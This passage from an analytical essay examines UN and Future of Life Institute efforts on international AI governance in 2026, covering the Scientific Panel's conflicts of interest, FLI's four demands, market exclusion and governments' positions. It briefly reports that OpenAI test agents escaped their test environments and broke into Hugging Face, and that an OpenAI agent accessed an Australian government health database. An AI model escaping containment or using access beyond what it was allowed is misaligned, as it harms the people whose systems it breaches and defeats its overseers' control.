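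They make a similar point about the report's contents. The report gives more space to catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing AI systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members, and it does not explain how the Panel ranked its topics. It also warns about AI developers assessing themselves, yet relies on their test results. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its methods, its disagreements and every member's interests. They also want a standing committee that could exclude members from work where they have a conflict of interest, and pooled funding that no single donor could tie to a particular result. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that recommended the Panel, so she was not opposed to the idea. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network.

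In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. How much such ties matter depends on what they are, since an old research grant to a member's university is very different from a current salary.

The United Nations has required members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict since before these criticisms appeared. Disclosure to the UN deals with only part of the problem, because it does not let outsiders check whether a member should have stepped aside.

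Panel members have also disagreed in public about how to discuss AI's dangers. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joëlle Barral, a member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Three weeks later, Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for a global body to oversee AI, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). He could do so as an individual, but the Panel he co-chairs has no power to recommend such a body.

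## The institute's call for binding limits in 2026

The Scientific Panel can describe the dangers of AI and the Global Dialogue can discuss them, but neither can stop a company from building a dangerous system. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had meanwhile been working out what a stronger international agreement would contain. It announced a redesigned website on global governance in *What does global governance of AI look like?*, its newsletter on the events of June 2026. The site includes an "AI Treaty Builder" that lets visitors put together an agreement from its components.

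The website, the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, makes the case for an international system and compares existing efforts with what FLI thinks such a system needs. It divides the subject into seven parts:

- red lines, meaning practices that every country would prohibit;
- safety standards for developers;
- technical cooperation, such as joint safety research;
- emergency response;
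- benefit sharing;
- compliance mechanisms, which check whether countries keep their promises and enforce them;
- institutions to run the system.

FLI grades existing initiatives against its criteria for these parts as "nonexistent", "insufficient" or "sufficient". Compliance gets the lowest grade because FLI found no initiative that covers it. FLI considers this a serious gap because rival states may refuse to sign an agreement if they cannot reliably tell whether the others are obeying it. It sees promise in mechanisms built into AI hardware. For example, a chip might report how much computing it has done, so that inspectors could detect a large training run without seeing the model.

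The finding depends on what counts as an international initiative. The European Union's AI Act has enforcement procedures that apply across its member states, and FLI commented on draft rules for those procedures in April 2026, so it presumably didn't count regional law.

Emergency response was the other part for which FLI found nothing. That finding may already be out of date. FLI wrote at least some of the text before the Panel and the Dialogue began work, since it calls both forthcoming. By late September, the United States and China had a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

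A related FLI project, "Promoting a Global AI Agreement", aims to reduce the global risks of advanced AI and to keep its benefits from being concentrated in a few places. The second aim is partly a way to win support for an agreement, because FLI expects many countries without leading AI companies to join only if they get a share of the benefits.

### The September demands

AI was one of the main subjects when the General Assembly opened in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it came up in 128 of 194 speeches, up from five in 2022. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On 21 September the Scientific Panel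 warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The next day, Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

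FLI responded on 24 September with a statement by Anthony Aguirre, now its president and chief executive. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and help for poorer countries, but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to introduce and enforce four measures immediately:

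1. Licensing: AI companies would have to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it and again before they release it.
2. Liability: companies would be liable in general, and their executives would face criminal liability if a system caused significant harm.
3. A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones.
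4. Market exclusion: countries would shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

The word "guarantee" makes the first measure much stricter than it may sound. Bengio had said in July that scientists could not yet give such a guarantee for more capable AI. A regulator who took FLI's wording literally would have to refuse to license any such system, which would amount to a moratorium.

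Most of the September demands were at least two years old. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) backed licensing, audits and liability. It also supported a pause on experiments with the most advanced AI and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). It did not mention criminal liability for executives or exclusion from markets.

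The way FLI spoke about AI in connection with the UN had changed more. In 2023 it had accepted voluntary rules on risk management and written for the UN's development agenda. In 2026 Aguirre addressed governments directly, demanded enforceable limits and did not ask the UN to do anything. Some of the contrast comes from the type of document, since a press statement can be blunter than a reply to a UN consultation.

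### How market exclusion could work

Aguirre did not explain how a country would exclude a company, but the legal basis is fairly simple. A government decides what companies may sell on its territory, wherever they are based, so it would not need a treaty. It could require a licence for advanced AI services and ask the developer for evidence from independent tests. If the evidence fell short, the government could ban local businesses and public bodies from buying the service and order app stores and payment firms to stop handling it. A foreign developer that ignored these rules would lose its customers in that country.

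The rules of a large market can also change what a company does elsewhere. Developers spend heavily on training a model and then sell it around the world, so following one strict set of rules everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining separate versions. This is often called the Brussels effect, after European Union rules that companies came to apply worldwide.

In June 2026, the US commerce secretary placed export controls on Anthropic's newest AI models and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. The episode gives some idea of how far one government's order can reach, though these were export limits imposed by the company's own government, which has far more power over it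 than a foreign regulator does. The practical difficulty of separating users would be similar under a foreign regulator's order.

The episode also illustrates the main weakness of exclusion. A country that shuts out an American developer cuts off its own users' access, as Washington did in June. A small country would suffer more than the company, which could simply leave. Exclusion is a much more credible threat from the European Union, or from a group of countries acting together.

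A group would need common standards, and so something like the scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues, which extends standards, licensing and liability to the global level. FLI's first two demands would supply the national laws for such a scheme. But Trager and colleagues would restrict trade with a whole country that fails to regulate its companies, while FLI would exclude the individual company. Under FLI's approach, a firm that met the requirements could keep its customers even if its home government refused to cooperate.

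Recursive self-improvement would be harder to control in this way, because a company can use AI to improve its own models for months without selling anything. A foreign regulator would have to make market access depend on what happens inside the laboratory, and would need inspectors or other evidence to verify it. Exclusion would also do little about models that anyone can download, since copies remain available after the developer leaves the market.

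### Brakel's statement and the case for an institution

On 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). FLI counted 22 countries. That figure may include later endorsements, or it may count the original signatories, two of whom were from Finland. The first countries to sign included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

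The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deploying a model. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds. In 2023, FLI had suggested creating a similar agency at some later date. But the leaders did not propose giving the institution the power to halt development, and their wording did not commit states to creating it.

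Mark Brakel, FLI's global director of policy, gave the institute's response on 28 September in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026). He wrote that world leaders had called for the creation of an institution, which is somewhat stronger than what they had signed. He described this call and the proposals from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for on-site inspectors as "excellent first steps".

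His one firm condition was that governments must not build a "liability shield" that would protect the companies from lawsuits, perhaps in return for accepting inspections. The companies could argue that they should not have to pay for harm from a system that inspectors had approved. FLI's objection is understandable, because inspectors can miss problems and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for them itself.

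Brakel also cited Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, who had urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and to keep the limits until research had made it safe. Brakel wanted governments to invest in hardware verification so that China and the United States could both join a future agreement.

Brakel's statement makes it unlikely that FLI had given up on international institutions, although Aguirre's, read by itself, could suggest that it had. On its *Policy and Research* web page, which it updated after the September events, FLI also says that it advocates at the UN for "a new international agency to govern AI". This is weaker evidence, because FLI may not have revised that part of the page for some time. The same part refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which changed its name in 2025.

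FLI seems to have changed the order of the steps it wants. In 2023 it wanted the UN to create a forum and a panel first, and perhaps an agency later. In 2026 it wanted countries to limit AI at home immediately while they prepared an international agreement. This would let countries act without waiting for the UN, where almost two years passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first meeting of the Global Dialogue. But FLI itself notes on its governance website that the risks of AI do not stay within one jurisdiction. Strict rules in thirty countries would not protect them from a system that a company built in another country.

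### A global framework, narrow agreements or national control

Guterres wanted the UN to remain central to AI governance. At the opening of the Global Dialogue in July, he said that AI was an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. In November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

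The best argument for his approach is that a UN framework would give more countries a say in the rules. Under FLI's four measures, a few large economies would in practice set them, because most countries have no leading AI company to license and too small a market to put pressure on one. A UN framework could also stop developers from moving to wherever the rules are weakest, if enough countries joined.

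The deadline is ambitious, given that member states needed eleven months after the Compact just to agree on the terms of a panel that cannot make recommendations. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to bring governments to a final agreement.

The company leaders who addressed the Security Council proposed more limited measures. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for states to verify one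 another's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.

Rivals can sign a narrow agreement without settling their larger disputes, and its verification system could later support stricter limits. Companies also know their own systems better than any government does. Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist had gone further by proposing an international body with authority to slow development when necessary.

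That is fairly close to FLI's position on institutions. The larger disagreement is about what companies should do before such a body exists. Bengio told the Council that the race between them was "the product of choices" and that they could slow down now. The companies can reasonably reply that a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But this is also an argument for FLI's licences, because a legal limit would bind every company in a market at once. Stanciuc reports that Bengio also called for licensing of the most advanced AI.

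Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the OpenAI agents had attacked, saw the greatest danger in an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI and mandatory sharing of agents' full activity records, and he warned against letting fear drive decisions. FLI also opposes concentrated power, but its licences could increase it if only the richest developers could afford to prove their systems safe.

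The US government rejected international control altogether. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

The American case against global governance is strongest on accountability. Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not an international agency, and rival states could use a seat in one to slow American companies down. The Trump administration still exercises some oversight of companies. In June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary 30-day government review of some advanced models before release, and his administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic that month.

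This position makes a binding UN agreement very difficult. The Security Council can adopt decisions that all member states must follow, but the United States and China can each veto them. FLI's national measures avoid the veto, but they need governments willing to confront American companies and perhaps the American government.

### Rights groups and the Global Dialogue

Many civil society groups thought the more urgent problem was who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points to the concentration of AI capabilities in the United States and China. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other channels for cooperation are shrinking rapidly.

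Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026) report in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* that more than 2,000 people and organisations took part in Geneva. They considered it critical that human rights was one of the four main themes. The theme also gives campaigners a way to raise corporate accountability without waiting for a new treaty. Under UN principles from 2011, governments should protect people from abuses by companies and ensure that victims can get a remedy. These principles are not binding, but they cover discrimination and surveillance by today's AI systems as well as future disasters.

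FLI's demand for company liability could serve the same purpose. Türk's support for limits on recursive self-improvement shows that concern for human rights and fear of losing control of AI can lead to the same policy. There is more tension over prescriptive rules. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the global dialogue* asked the Dialogue to collect good practices and flexible policy frameworks instead of pursuing detailed rules, so that African countries could design policies that suit their own economies. A uniform licensing system like the one FLI wants could leave them less room to do so.

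There is no known FLI submission to that consultation, and no known record of FLI speaking or organising an event at the Geneva meeting. Its newsletter on June's events promoted the governance website, a short film and a podcast on global governance, but not the Dialogue, which opened in the first week of July. The Dialogue had so many participants that some FLI staff may well have attended. FLI has people working in Geneva, so access was probably not the main obstacle, although Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue as only "partly open" to civil society. FLI was still willing to work with UN bodies on other subjects, and co-sponsored a New York forum on autonomous weapons with six governments and the UN's human rights office.
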